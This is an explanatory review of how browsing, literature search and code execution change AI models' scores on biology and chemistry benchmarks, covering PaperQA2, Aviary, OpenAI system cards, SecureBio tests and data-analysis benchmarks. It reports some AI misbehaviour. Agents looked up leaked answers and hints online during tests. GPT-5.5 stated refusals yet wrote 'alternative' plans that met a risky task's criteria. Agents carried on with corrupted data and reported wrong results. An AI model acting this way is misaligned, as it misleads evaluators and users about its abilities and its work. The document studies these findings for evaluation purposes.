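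In PaperQA2, GPT-4 Turbo selects which of four tools to use next. It usually begins with the search tool, which sends keywords to services such as Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. By default the tool gets a list of 12 papers. It skips any whose full text it can't obtain and splits the rest into passages of about 2,250 tokens.

The evidence tool compares these passages with the question by meaning, as Coscientist's search of manuals did, and keeps the 30 closest. A language model then reads each passage separately, summarizes whatever might help answer the question, and scores its relevance out of 10. The summaries are only 200 to 400 tokens long, so PaperQA2 can draw on far more text than would fit in one prompt.

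If a passage scores 8 or more, the agent can use the citation tool on the paper it came from. This tool collects papers that cite these high-scoring papers or are cited by them, and keeps up to 12 that are linked to at least a third of the high-scoring papers. Finally, the answer tool gives the best summaries to a language model, which either writes an answer with citations or replies that it cannot answer.

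The agent can also go back, for example to search with different keywords when the papers it found look irrelevant. In its most accurate runs, it searched again only occasionally, averaging 1.26 searches per question. It used about 14.5 papers and cost $1 to $3 per question.

### PaperQA2 and biologists on LitQA2

Every LitQA2 question has an option for "insufficient information", so a system or a person can decline to answer. Skarlinski and colleagues therefore report two scores:

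accuracy = correct answers / all questions

precision = correct answers / questions attempted

| | Accuracy | Precision | Share attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA with its original settings | 36.7% | 76.5% | about 48% |
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% | about 78% |
| Nine biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% | about 92% |

The last column is accuracy divided by precision. It is approximate because some questions have no answer in the literature, and declining to answer them counts as correct.

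Skarlinski and colleagues also tested leading models without retrieval. All of them scored below the original PaperQA on both measures, so their accuracy was under 36.7% and the gain from PaperQA2 was above 29 points. However, a large gain was likely because FutureHouse's question writers regularly tried drafts on ChatGPT to make sure it couldn't easily answer them. On questions that arise in scientists' own work, models without retrieval would probably do better and retrieval would add less.

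PaperQA2 and the biologists were about equally accurate. The nine biologists' scores varied widely, so their average is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. PaperQA2's precision was 11 points higher than theirs, more than chance would explain. The agent's announcement, *PaperQA2* (Rodriques, 2024), claims higher accuracy than PhD- and postdoc-level researchers, but the paper shows an advantage only in precision.

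Some of the difference in precision probably comes from how willing each side was to guess. PaperQA2 was instructed to decline when the evidence was insufficient, and it declined 22% of the questions. The biologists declined about 8%. They earned a bonus for a correct answer and no less for a wrong answer than for declining, so it made sense for them to guess. Penalising wrong answers might have raised their precision.

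FutureHouse had tuned PaperQA2 on LitQA2, so the agent might have become good at only those questions. To check, the researchers wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was finished. With GPT-4 Turbo writing the answers, accuracy was 64.4% on the old questions and 63.7% on the new ones, and they concluded that their improvements carried over to unseen questions. But precision fell from 91.3% to 81.8%, and by 10 to 11 points with Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new questions may just have been harder, but 82% is a safer estimate of PaperQA2's precision on questions it was not tuned on. That is above the biologists' 74%, though their score covers both sets of questions.

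PaperQA2 also did well on a writing task. FutureHouse had it write encyclopaedia articles about 240 human genes, and experts checked statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. They found that the cited sources did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. FutureHouse did not have a model write the same articles without retrieval, so this test doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

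### Which parts of PaperQA2 mattered

Skarlinski and colleagues then removed or changed one part of PaperQA2 at a time and ran LitQA2 again. Accuracy dropped most clearly when the answer tool received raw passages instead of scored summaries. But summaries helped only when a strong model wrote them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote them, PaperQA2 was less accurate than with no summaries. This may partly explain why the original PaperQA, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, did so much worse.

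Accuracy also fell when PaperQA2 had to search, gather evidence and answer in a fixed order. Skarlinski and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent being unable to search again after a poor result. In a similar test with only PaperQA's three original tools, FutureHouse found that letting the agent choose the order improved accuracy and helped it find the right paper, while precision hardly changed.

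Without the citation tool, PaperQA2 found the right paper less often. It also seemed less accurate, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.069). Summarising more passages helped considerably up to about ten per question and only slightly from ten to thirty. Better software for extracting text from PDFs made no measurable difference, probably because the answer is usually in a single passage.

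The original PaperQA and PaperQA2 both searched scientific papers, yet their accuracy differed by 29 points, about as much as the gain from retrieval. Knowing only that a model was tested "with literature search" is therefore little help in judging how well it could have done.

### Sequence tools and small trained models

SeqQA, part of the LAB-Bench benchmark, asks questions that biologists usually answer with software, such as how many pieces an enzyme will cut a DNA sequence into. The American institute ran parts of LAB-Bench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a joint report by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Without tools, the model scored well below experts on every part it took except TableQA. With software tools in a ReAct loop, it outscored the experts on SeqQA. NIST, the agency that housed the American institute, described this as a pilot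 of the method.

In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) tried to get similar results from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on many laptops. They gave it tools for finding genes in a DNA sequence, simulating laboratory steps and searching sequence databases. Even with these tools, it solved only 1% of the SeqQA tasks at first. Among other things, it had to learn that SeqQA numbers the letters of a sequence from 1, while the tools number them from 0.

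The researchers first trained the model to imitate 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model. Then they had it attempt the training questions itself, trained it on the attempts that ended in a correct answer, and repeated the cycle eight times. Imitation raised its score a lot, and the cycles added another 14 points. On test questions that had never been online, the small model then did at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same tools.

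Running the agent many times on each question and taking the most common answer raised the score further, to 86% with 32 attempts and 89% with 945. The American institute's agent had scored 87%. One attempt cost about $0.07 with Claude and $0.00066 with the small model, so 945 attempts with the small model cost about $0.62 per question, excluding training. FutureHouse had paid its human participants between $4 and $12 per question.

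Voting accounted for about 20 points of the agents' scores and also raised Claude's score without tools by about 10 points. As with token budgets, a fair comparison would therefore give the agents and Claude without tools the same number of attempts.

The scores without tools may also be too low, because Narayanan and colleagues did not prompt Claude to reason step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude scored 89% without tools. Anthropic had reported a higher score, 96.5%, probably because its prompt asked for reasoning. A better prompt might also have raised the SeqQA score without tools, and so made the gain from tools smaller. Claude did worse on GSM8K when it had a calculator, much as GPT-4o had done worse on chemistry exams with ChemToolAgent, but tools helped on the study's other four tasks.

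Narayanan and colleagues used the same training method for LitQA2, with a version of PaperQA2 that searched a local collection of papers. The small model's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. Claude, with the same tools and a majority vote, reached 89%. The test had only 49 questions, so the margins of error are about 13 points for the small model and 9 for Claude. Only Claude's score is clearly above the biologists' 68%.

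However, the agents had an easier search than the biologists. The agents searched a collection of about 5,500 papers that PaperQA2 had retrieved in earlier runs on the same questions, whereas the biologists had to search the whole literature. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact and that people might have done better with more suitable software.

### Newer models without tools

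While FutureHouse was improving its agents, models without tools were improving too. In 2024 they mostly scored below people with a browser, but a year later some scored higher. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models from the previous three years on eight benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench. The best models outscored human experts on several of the hardest. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the top score more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. On the full test, according to Epoch AI, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities.

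LAB-Bench scores rose too. Laurent and colleagues report that models and agents came close to the maximum score or passed the human score on several parts, including CloningScenarios, though its baseline was weak. DbQA remained hard for the models they tested for the benchmark's 2026 successor.

A new model can change both the score with tools and the score without them. Suppose an old model scored 40% without tools and 85% with them. If its successor scores 80% without tools, tools can add at most 20 points, so the old gain of 45 points would greatly overstate their effect. An old gain can also understate the effect, because newer models may be better at using tools. The small model in *Aviary* gained almost nothing from its sequence tools before training but a great deal from them afterwards.

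Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. ProtocolQA mainly requires general knowledge and reasoning, which models can acquire in training, so the gain from tools measured on older models is likely to shrink on questions like these. DbQA requires specific records that a model is unlikely to have memorised, so the model will still need to look them up.

LitQA2, like DbQA, was originally a good test of retrieval, but it is becoming less useful for this. Papers that were recent in 2024 may be in the training data of later models. The questions may be too, since Narayanan and colleagues found that websites had reposted them without the marker that lets AI developers filter them out. A model might therefore score highly without tools only because it has seen the answers. To measure what retrieval adds for a new model, testers need questions about papers published after the model's training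 data ends.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as "without tools". *ToolUniverse* (2025), which describes a platform of scientific tools for agents, includes a comparison on 60 DbQA and 70 SeqQA questions. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with and without the platform and using the same model both times. Both agents can already write and run programs, so the test measures how much specialist tools add to that ability, not how much tools add to a bare model. Any gain therefore can't be compared directly with one from 2024, when the starting point was a model with no tools.

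## 2025 and 2026: browsing in AI developers' biology and chemistry tests

AI developers use biology tests to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards before release. They publish the results in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model and what they did to make it safe. In some of its 2025 cards, OpenAI compared the same model with and without web browsing. On the biology tests for which OpenAI gives figures, browsing added 0 to 7 points, far less than FutureHouse had gained from literature search on LitQA2.

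### The deep research card

Deep research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. It uses an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and can also run Python code. For its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested both the released model and a research version without the final safety training. It tried several settings, including with and without browsing, to get the best performance it could.

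One of the tests is the open-answer version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI made it by removing the multiple-choice options from 108 of LAB-Bench's questions about faulty protocols. Each question presents a commonly used published protocol with a serious mistake added, describes what happened in the lab and asks how to fix the protocol. In an invented example, the wash buffer in a DNA purification contains no ethanol, and almost no DNA comes out at the end. The answer is to add ethanol, because without it the wash carries the DNA away. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of lab experience took the same test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%.

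BioLP-Bench also has short-answer questions about problems with lab protocols. WMDP is a large set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful for making weapons. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote an unpublished multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves.

The table shows what OpenAI found when it ran these four tests with and without browsing.

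| Test | Questions | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain in points | Already published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 108 | 27% | 28% | 1 | Yes |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | – | – | 2 | Yes |
| WMDP biology | 1,520 | 87% | 90% | 3 | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 68% | 72% | 4 | No |

The 72% tacit-knowledge score is almost certainly the one with browsing. OpenAI lists the two scores in an order that implies browsing lowered the result, but it then reports a 4% gain from browsing. The number of tacit-knowledge questions comes from a later card.

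Only the WMDP gain is clearly larger than chance. Its margin of error is about 2 points, even treating the two runs as unrelated. The same calculation gives a margin of about 12 points for ProtocolQA, so browsing might have helped a fair amount there or not at all. For BioLP-Bench the margin is about 5 points, and probably wider because all 800 questions come from 11 protocols. OpenAI warns that its own confidence intervals can be too narrow because they don't account for chance in which questions were included in the test.

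OpenAI also used 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It says browsing improved performance because the model found useful information online, but doesn't give the size of the improvement. With browsing, the research version scored 62% and the released version 55%. That 7-point gap is bigger than any gain from browsing in the table.

Safety training may therefore have hidden some of the benefit of browsing. At least three of the four comparisons used the released model, which on another test refused to answer questions about the physical steps of making a biological weapon. If it also declined or held back on some questions in the four tests, browsing could not have raised its score on those. A comparison using the research version would show more clearly what browsing adds to the model's abilities.

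### Answers found online

OpenAI's best measurement of answer leakage comes from cybersecurity. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. People often publish their solutions online. With 12 attempts at each challenge, deep research solved 91% of the university-level ones with browsing and 55% without.

OpenAI then looked for and removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. The success rate for a single attempt with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level challenges, and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. These lower scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. The correction is imperfect because some of the removed attempts might have succeeded without the hints, but most of the apparent gain seems to have come from hints and solutions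 found online.

OpenAI did not publish a similar count for biology. It considered the virology and tacit-knowledge tests safe from leakage because nobody had posted their questions online. For the published tests, it argued that leakage couldn't have mattered much because browsing had barely raised the scores. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the model could have found some leaked answers while browsing made it get other questions wrong, leaving only a small overall gain.

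ProtocolQA later turned out to have this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a version of o3 trained not to refuse. With browsing, it scored 43%, about one question above the median expert's 42%, and was the only o3 or o4-mini model to reach the expert's score. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a lower score for the same system after "further decontamination efforts", and no model in the comparison reached the median expert.

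By August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI had a procedure for running ProtocolQA with browsing. It removed a list of blocked websites from the search results. A classifier then flagged transcripts in which the model seemed to have cheated, and people reviewed every flagged case. In other tests, OpenAI kept leaked answers out of the scores by plotting only the results without browsing, so readers can't see how much browsing adds.

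Browsing can also make a score too low. On SimpleQA, a set of general factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4%, while o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key.

### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary High rating

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, combining deep research with a visual browser and a terminal for running code. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI defines High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Fortune took the rating to mean that the agent could do this, but OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that it could and had "chosen to take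 a precautionary approach".

The test scores alone would not have justified the rating. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. On the tacit-knowledge test, it scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, as had every other model. It scored highest of the models on ProtocolQA, but still below the median expert. An outside review, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, concluded that the agent's results on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests were similar to o3's, which is a fair summary of the biology results. The similarity is weak evidence about the effect of browsing, however, because o3 could also browse in at least some of these tests.

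OpenAI's explanation was that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that small improvements could add up to a model that reached it even if no single step looked important. OpenAI had already said in the deep research card that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also predicted that upcoming models would reach High.

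Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also each spent three to five hours using a version of the agent trained not to refuse, and rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would be especially useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had lab experience. But they also found wrong details that could waste months of a fairly experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The agent was weaker on tasks that required it to operate software, partly because of technical faults.

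AI Lab Watch criticised the decision for the opposite reason, pointing out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities and that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not give novices meaningful help. If ChatGPT agent's scores were close enough to the threshold to justify precautions, o3's probably were too. The new rating therefore seems to be due more to a change in how much evidence OpenAI required than to a large gain from the agent's tools.

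### Unwritten knowledge and what a search can find

Browsing might be expected to add little to these tests, because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but seldom write it down, and a search engine can find only what someone has written. OpenAI and Gryphon chose some of their questions because answering them would normally require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Other questions had answers that only people who had tried the protocol would know.

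This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it implies that browsing would help least with tacit knowledge and more with ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols. Deep research instead gained 4 points on the tacit-knowledge test and 1 on ProtocolQA. OpenAI also found a 7-point gain on the tacit-knowledge test for o3 but none for the smaller o4-mini.

These differences are too small to prove much. A gain of 7 points on 60 questions is about four questions. If browsing corrected four wrong answers in a single run and made no right answers wrong, the margin of error would be about 6 points. It would be wider if browsing also made some right answers wrong. Averaging over repeated attempts, as OpenAI does, would narrow it only somewhat.

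The gains could still be real. Even if an answer isn't online, related information might be, and that may be enough to rule out some of the options in a multiple-choice test. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the virology questions. On ProtocolQA, a model could in principle look up the original protocol and compare it with the altered one, yet deep research got more than 70% of the questions wrong with browsing. Perhaps it could already produce the correct steps for these common protocols, but often couldn't identify which change would cause the result described.

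OpenAI reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent on two sets of questions. The first set was 15 questions that o3 usually got wrong from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio had helped develop. The agent failed on them too. The second set was ten questions from World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare expertise, that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. Some of them needed a fact that appears in only one paper. The agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

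With only ten questions, this result could be luck. An agent with o3's 15% chance of getting each question right would get at least four right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically failed, which may make o3 look a little worse than it is. But the result fits FutureHouse's finding that retrieval raised scores a lot on LitQA2, where the answers were also in particular papers.

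Partway through the same assessment, ChatGPT agent stopped carrying out long sequences of searches, reasoning and code, and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on two further SecureBio tests. These scores don't measure how much browsing adds, because SecureBio used only ten questions from each test and the agent lost thinking time as well as tools. They do show a risk of testing a product through its public interface, where the developer may change the settings without telling the tester.

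TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, would be well suited to a proper comparison. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own labs, and they had to substantially change several steps of any protocol taken from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, with realistic mistakes such as poor technique when breaking up a sample. OpenAI had 12 other PhD scientists answer the questions, and they found them hard enough that a score of 36.4% reached the 80th percentile.

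GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's written results don't give separate scores for either model with and without browsing. Any gain from browsing would have to come from related information, because the protocols themselves are not online. Comparing that gain with the one on ProtocolQA would show how much the benefit of browsing depends on the protocol being public.

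### The 2026 cards and SecureBio's assessments

OpenAI's written results contain fewer comparisons over time. The table covers the biology tests in each card, along with SecureBio's own report on GPT-5.5.

| Model or agent | Date | Gain from browsing | Tools described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2025 | Figures for four tests | Browsing and Python |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Figures for tacit knowledge only | Browsing in some tests |
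| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | "Some uplift" on tacit knowledge, no figure | Browsing in most tests |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None given | Filtered browsing for ProtocolQA |
| GPT-5.5, tested by SecureBio | April 2026 | None given | Listed for tasks done by agents |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | None given | A computer and browser for one protein task |
| GPT-5.6, updated version | August 2026 | None given | A computer and browser for one protein task |

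GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training on the life sciences, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, an unpublished test about how changes to a protocol affect the result. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% and used more tokens. OpenAI made this comparison to show the benefit of the extra training, and it doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The only risk test for which OpenAI says the model had a computer and a browser is the protein task, in which a model has to pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target.

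In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the High rating depends more on test scores than it did for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI sets a threshold for each of four tests, based on how well experts did, and both new models passed three: the virology test, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct to avoid underestimating the models' abilities, so the best score, 83%, is an upper estimate.

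ProtocolQA was the exception. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models, scored 44%, below the 54% threshold but above the median expert's 42%. Deep research had scored 28% a year and a half earlier. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.6 could browse in this test, so browsing may account for some of the difference, but better models have probably raised the score by far more than the 1 point that deep research gained from browsing.

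The rating also covers chemistry, but all four tests are about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the biology results to rate both fields. It ran the chemistry part of WMDP on deep research but left the results out of the card. We therefore can't tell from its published comparisons whether browsing would help someone make a chemical weapon. We also can't infer this from the gains that chemistry agents got from specialist software, because web search is a different kind of tool.

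Scores on the virology questions are hard to compare over time because the format changed. In the early cards, the model chose one answer, and people averaged 40%. Since GPT-5, the model has had to select every true statement from a list of four to ten, and it gets no credit if it misses one or includes a false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in this format, so a score of 50% now is a much stronger result than 60% was in February 2025.

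GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, before its release. That was higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5 had scored 41.4% the previous summer, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model to have beaten all the experts. SecureBio lists the tools available for the tasks in which agents design DNA or use protein software, but it doesn't say whether models had any tools when they answered the virology questions. Tools could therefore account for some of the rise of almost 11 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though a better model is the more likely explanation.

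SecureBio's figures also show how much refusals can distort comparisons between developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens. It beat GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, but these may have been easier. The effect is just as large between versions of the same model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on a DNA-screening task that the safeguarded version refused to do.

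Tools make refusals harder to score. In one planning task, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but often searched the web and wrote an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original task. Scoring every refusal as zero would miss the help in those answers, and excluding refusals would leave no runs to score. SecureBio therefore reports both the refusal rate and a score that includes these answers.

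## 2025 and 2026: agents that analyse biological data by running code

The biology questions in OpenAI's system cards fit in a prompt, so a model could at least attempt them without tools. Most datasets are too large for a prompt. A sequencing study can produce tens of gigabytes of data, which a model can't read without running programs. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks in which an agent has to analyse data files with code. The best agents now do well on short, clearly specified analyses but fail most problems in which they have to choose the analysis themselves. Few studies ran the same model without code, so it is hard to tell how much of the agents' success is due to it.

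### One analysis, step by step

One of the simplest tasks comes from *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten data analyses. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it called transcripts, and a sequencing machine reads these as many short fragments. The agent gets two files of fragments and one file of transcript sequences, and must count how many fragments came from each transcript. The data are simulated, so the testers know the right counts.

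The agent first lists the folder and prints a few lines of each file to see the format. It checks for Salmon, a standard counting program, and installs it if necessary. It then runs Salmon twice, first to build an index of the transcripts and then to match the fragments to them.

Suppose the second command fails because the agent mistyped a file name. Salmon prints an error message, the scaffold adds it to the prompt, and the model writes a corrected command. A model without code execution could make the same mistake but would get no sign that anything was wrong.

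Finally, the agent opens Salmon's output and saves each transcript's name and count. Salmon also reports a figure adjusted for the transcript's length and the total number of fragments. If the agent copied that column instead of the count, the numbers would be wrong, but the file would still have the correct layout and the script would run without an error message.

The model reads only what its commands print. It can therefore analyse files far larger than its prompt, but it can detect a fault in them only if the printed output reveals it.

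### BixBench and its successors

Several LAB-Bench researchers published BixBench in 2025. In this benchmark, an agent explores a biological dataset, runs a multi-step analysis and answers questions about the results. The reference answers are scientists' conclusions. In *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), Anthropic criticises this design because each conclusion depends on a series of subjective choices by one scientist, and another scientist might have chosen differently.

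When BixBench was released, leading agents answered only about 17 to 21% of its open-answer questions correctly, according to the preprint *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. The preprint reports far higher scores for newer agents on a checked set of 50 questions, with GPT-5.5 answering 49 correctly, GPT-5.4 answering 44 and Claude Opus 4.7 answering 42. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues also describe BixBench as mostly saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

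BixBench required code execution from the start, so code execution can't explain this rise. The models improved, but the test also changed. Ambiguous questions had been removed or revised for the checked set, so ambiguity probably caused some of the early failures. The newer agents also had "skills", which are written procedures for particular kinds of analysis. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes another agent with skills, gives a plausible reason why they help. Without them, an agent has to reconstruct the procedure from the task and its own knowledge, and is more likely to choose an unsuitable method or the wrong settings.

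GPT-5.5's lead of five questions over GPT-5.4 is also hard to interpret. Unlike the other two agents, GPT-5.5 had web access and an extra set of skills. BixBench had been public for some time, so GPT-5.5 could have found answers online.

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes a much longer test. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent starts from the raw data of a published study, 67 gigabytes on average, and must reproduce between 4 and 14 of the study's outputs, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two conditions. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the first 13 models, at 0.48, so it reproduced about half the outputs. By mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) page with 0.523.

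Averaged over all the models, outputs made directly from the raw data scored 0.30, and outputs that needed three or more stages of analysis scored 0.24. This drop is surprisingly small, since three stages that each had an independent 30% chance of success would all succeed only about 3% of the time. Apparently, agents that got through the first stage tended to get through the later ones, and many of the others failed early or broke down altogether. This fits Koch's review of the transcripts, in which stopping too soon and repeating the same failed step were about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in all runs.

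Koch's tasks specify the methods, because a different but valid method could give outputs that don't match the published ones. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out given methods, but not whether it can choose them.

### Corrupted and misleading inputs

On BioAgent Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every required step of all ten tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90% of the steps. These figures measure completion rather than accuracy, because Fa and colleagues told the grader, GPT-5.1, to prioritise completing the steps over getting the right results.

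The scaffold made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro completed 97% of the steps when run in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 68% in another scaffold, OpenCode, although it could run code in both.

Fa and colleagues corrupted some of the input files to see whether the agent checked its data. The agent identified the corruption in seven of the ten tasks but carried on in at least four of them. In three of those four, it tried to get around the problem, for example with a different analysis or downloaded reference data. In the fourth, it continued until a later program failed. It missed the corruption in the other three tasks and analysed the files as if they were sound. In one of these, which was a search for the mutation behind a family's cystic fibrosis, the researchers had scrambled the sample information so that it contradicted the prompt. The agent still reported a result, which was wrong.

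Decoy files caused fewer problems. The agent ignored them in eight of the ten tasks. In one of the remaining two, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending and so included an organism that did not belong in the analysis. In the other, it used a virus database to classify bacteria. Neither mistake would have stopped the code from running.

Fa and colleagues also padded the prompts with 800 to 1,900 words of related but useless background. Completion fell by 28 points on average. This is their least reliable result, because they ran each task only once with the padding. Completion fell by 100 points on three tasks, did not change on three and rose by 75 on one. The changes varied so much that the average has a margin of error of about 35 points, so the whole drop could be due to chance.

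Even with clean data and an unchanged prompt, the results often varied. Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on most tasks and compared the lists it produced:

overlap = items in both lists / items in either list

The overlap was 1 for the transcript task, although the agent used different Salmon settings across runs, and 0 for a list of mutations in laboratory-evolved bacteria. The average over the nine tasks with repeated runs is 0.48. The paper gives 0.43, apparently the result of dividing by ten instead of nine. An agent can therefore finish the same analysis every time but report different findings.

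### GeneBench-Pro and the reasoning budget

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) mainly tests whether an agent can choose the right analysis. It has 129 problems in genetics and related fields. For each one, the agent gets messy data files, a short prompt specifying what to estimate but not how, and a programming environment with standard scientific software. The environment has no internet connection, so the agent can't look up answers.

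All the data are simulated. With real data, competent analysts can make different defensible choices and get different answers. Over a long analysis, these differences would make many good attempts look wrong. Simulation let Li and Ho check that the right analysis recovers the answer and that plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different ones.

A typical problem has six points at which a wrong choice changes the result, and an agent passes only if every required value is right. An agent that made each of six independent choices correctly 80% of the time would pass only about 26% of the time.

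The best standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 28.7%, and a more expensive Pro version scored 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%, the highest among models from other developers. Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem, but they did not have people attempt the set.

They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with different amounts of reasoning before and between its actions. The tools were the same each time.

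| Reasoning setting | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Low | 14.4% |
| Medium | 22.5% |
| High | 24.4% |
| Extra high | 26.8% |
| Maximum | 28.7% |

The gains from the last few steps could be due to chance, but the overall rise of 25 points is too large for that. A model could hardly attempt these problems without code, but with code and no reasoning it solved very few of them. A fair comparison with and without code would therefore need the same reasoning setting in both runs.

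Faulty problems may explain some of the failures. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems but not the other 47, and their comments led to corrections. In one case, the reference answer came from a formula that did not match the method the problem was supposed to test.

### When the code runs but the analysis is wrong

One of the public GeneBench-Pro problems is about screening for an invented inherited condition. A child can have it only if both parents are carriers, and then the chance is one in four. The agent gets five tables of test results and background information. It has to estimate how likely a person with a negative test is to be a carrier anyway, and then the risk for a child of that person and a partner drawn from a list:

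risk = chance the person is a carrier × chance the partner is a carrier × 1/4

For people in the African-ancestry group, the correct chance of being a carrier after a negative test is 0.0396, and the correct final risk is 0.00277. The partner's chance must therefore be about 0.28. But only some of the partners on the list have been tested, and they are not typical of the rest. If an agent averaged over the tested partners and got 0.20, its code would multiply the three numbers correctly but return 0.00198, and the attempt would fail.

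An agent can make other mistakes without triggering an error message. The test often misses one type of mutation, a deletion, in the African-ancestry group, so an agent that calculates a single detection rate for everyone will underestimate that group's remaining risk after a negative test. Some people also have a signal that resembles the deletion but comes from similar DNA elsewhere in the genome, and an agent that treats this signal as a real deletion will wrongly count them as carriers.

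Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but made only a small cleaning fix when they should have changed the whole analysis. In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 removed some bad calibration runs and averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the same runs and also checked how each fragment varied with the gene. Two fragments disagreed with the rest, so it correctly averaged only the other four. Li and Ho picked this example from selected runs, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

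ChemToolAgent made the same kind of mistake in 2024, when it used the wrong frequency but multiplied correctly. The calculations are now much longer, and a wrong choice near the start is harder to detect from the final number.

Results on two LatchBio benchmarks also suggest that judgement is improving more slowly than the ability to operate software. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* tests whether agents can recover scientific conclusions from raw or nearly raw data without a prescribed method. The strongest agents passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4%. *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* uses a benchmark of 159 analyses of where genes are active in a tissue. GPT-5.5 took about half as long as GPT-5.4, but its accuracy was about the same, at 57.65% compared with 57.44%.

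### LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench, also from OpenAI, covers a wider range of work, from interpreting data to designing experiments and explaining results. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. Each task has about 25 grading criteria worth different numbers of points, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. The models could browse the internet freely.

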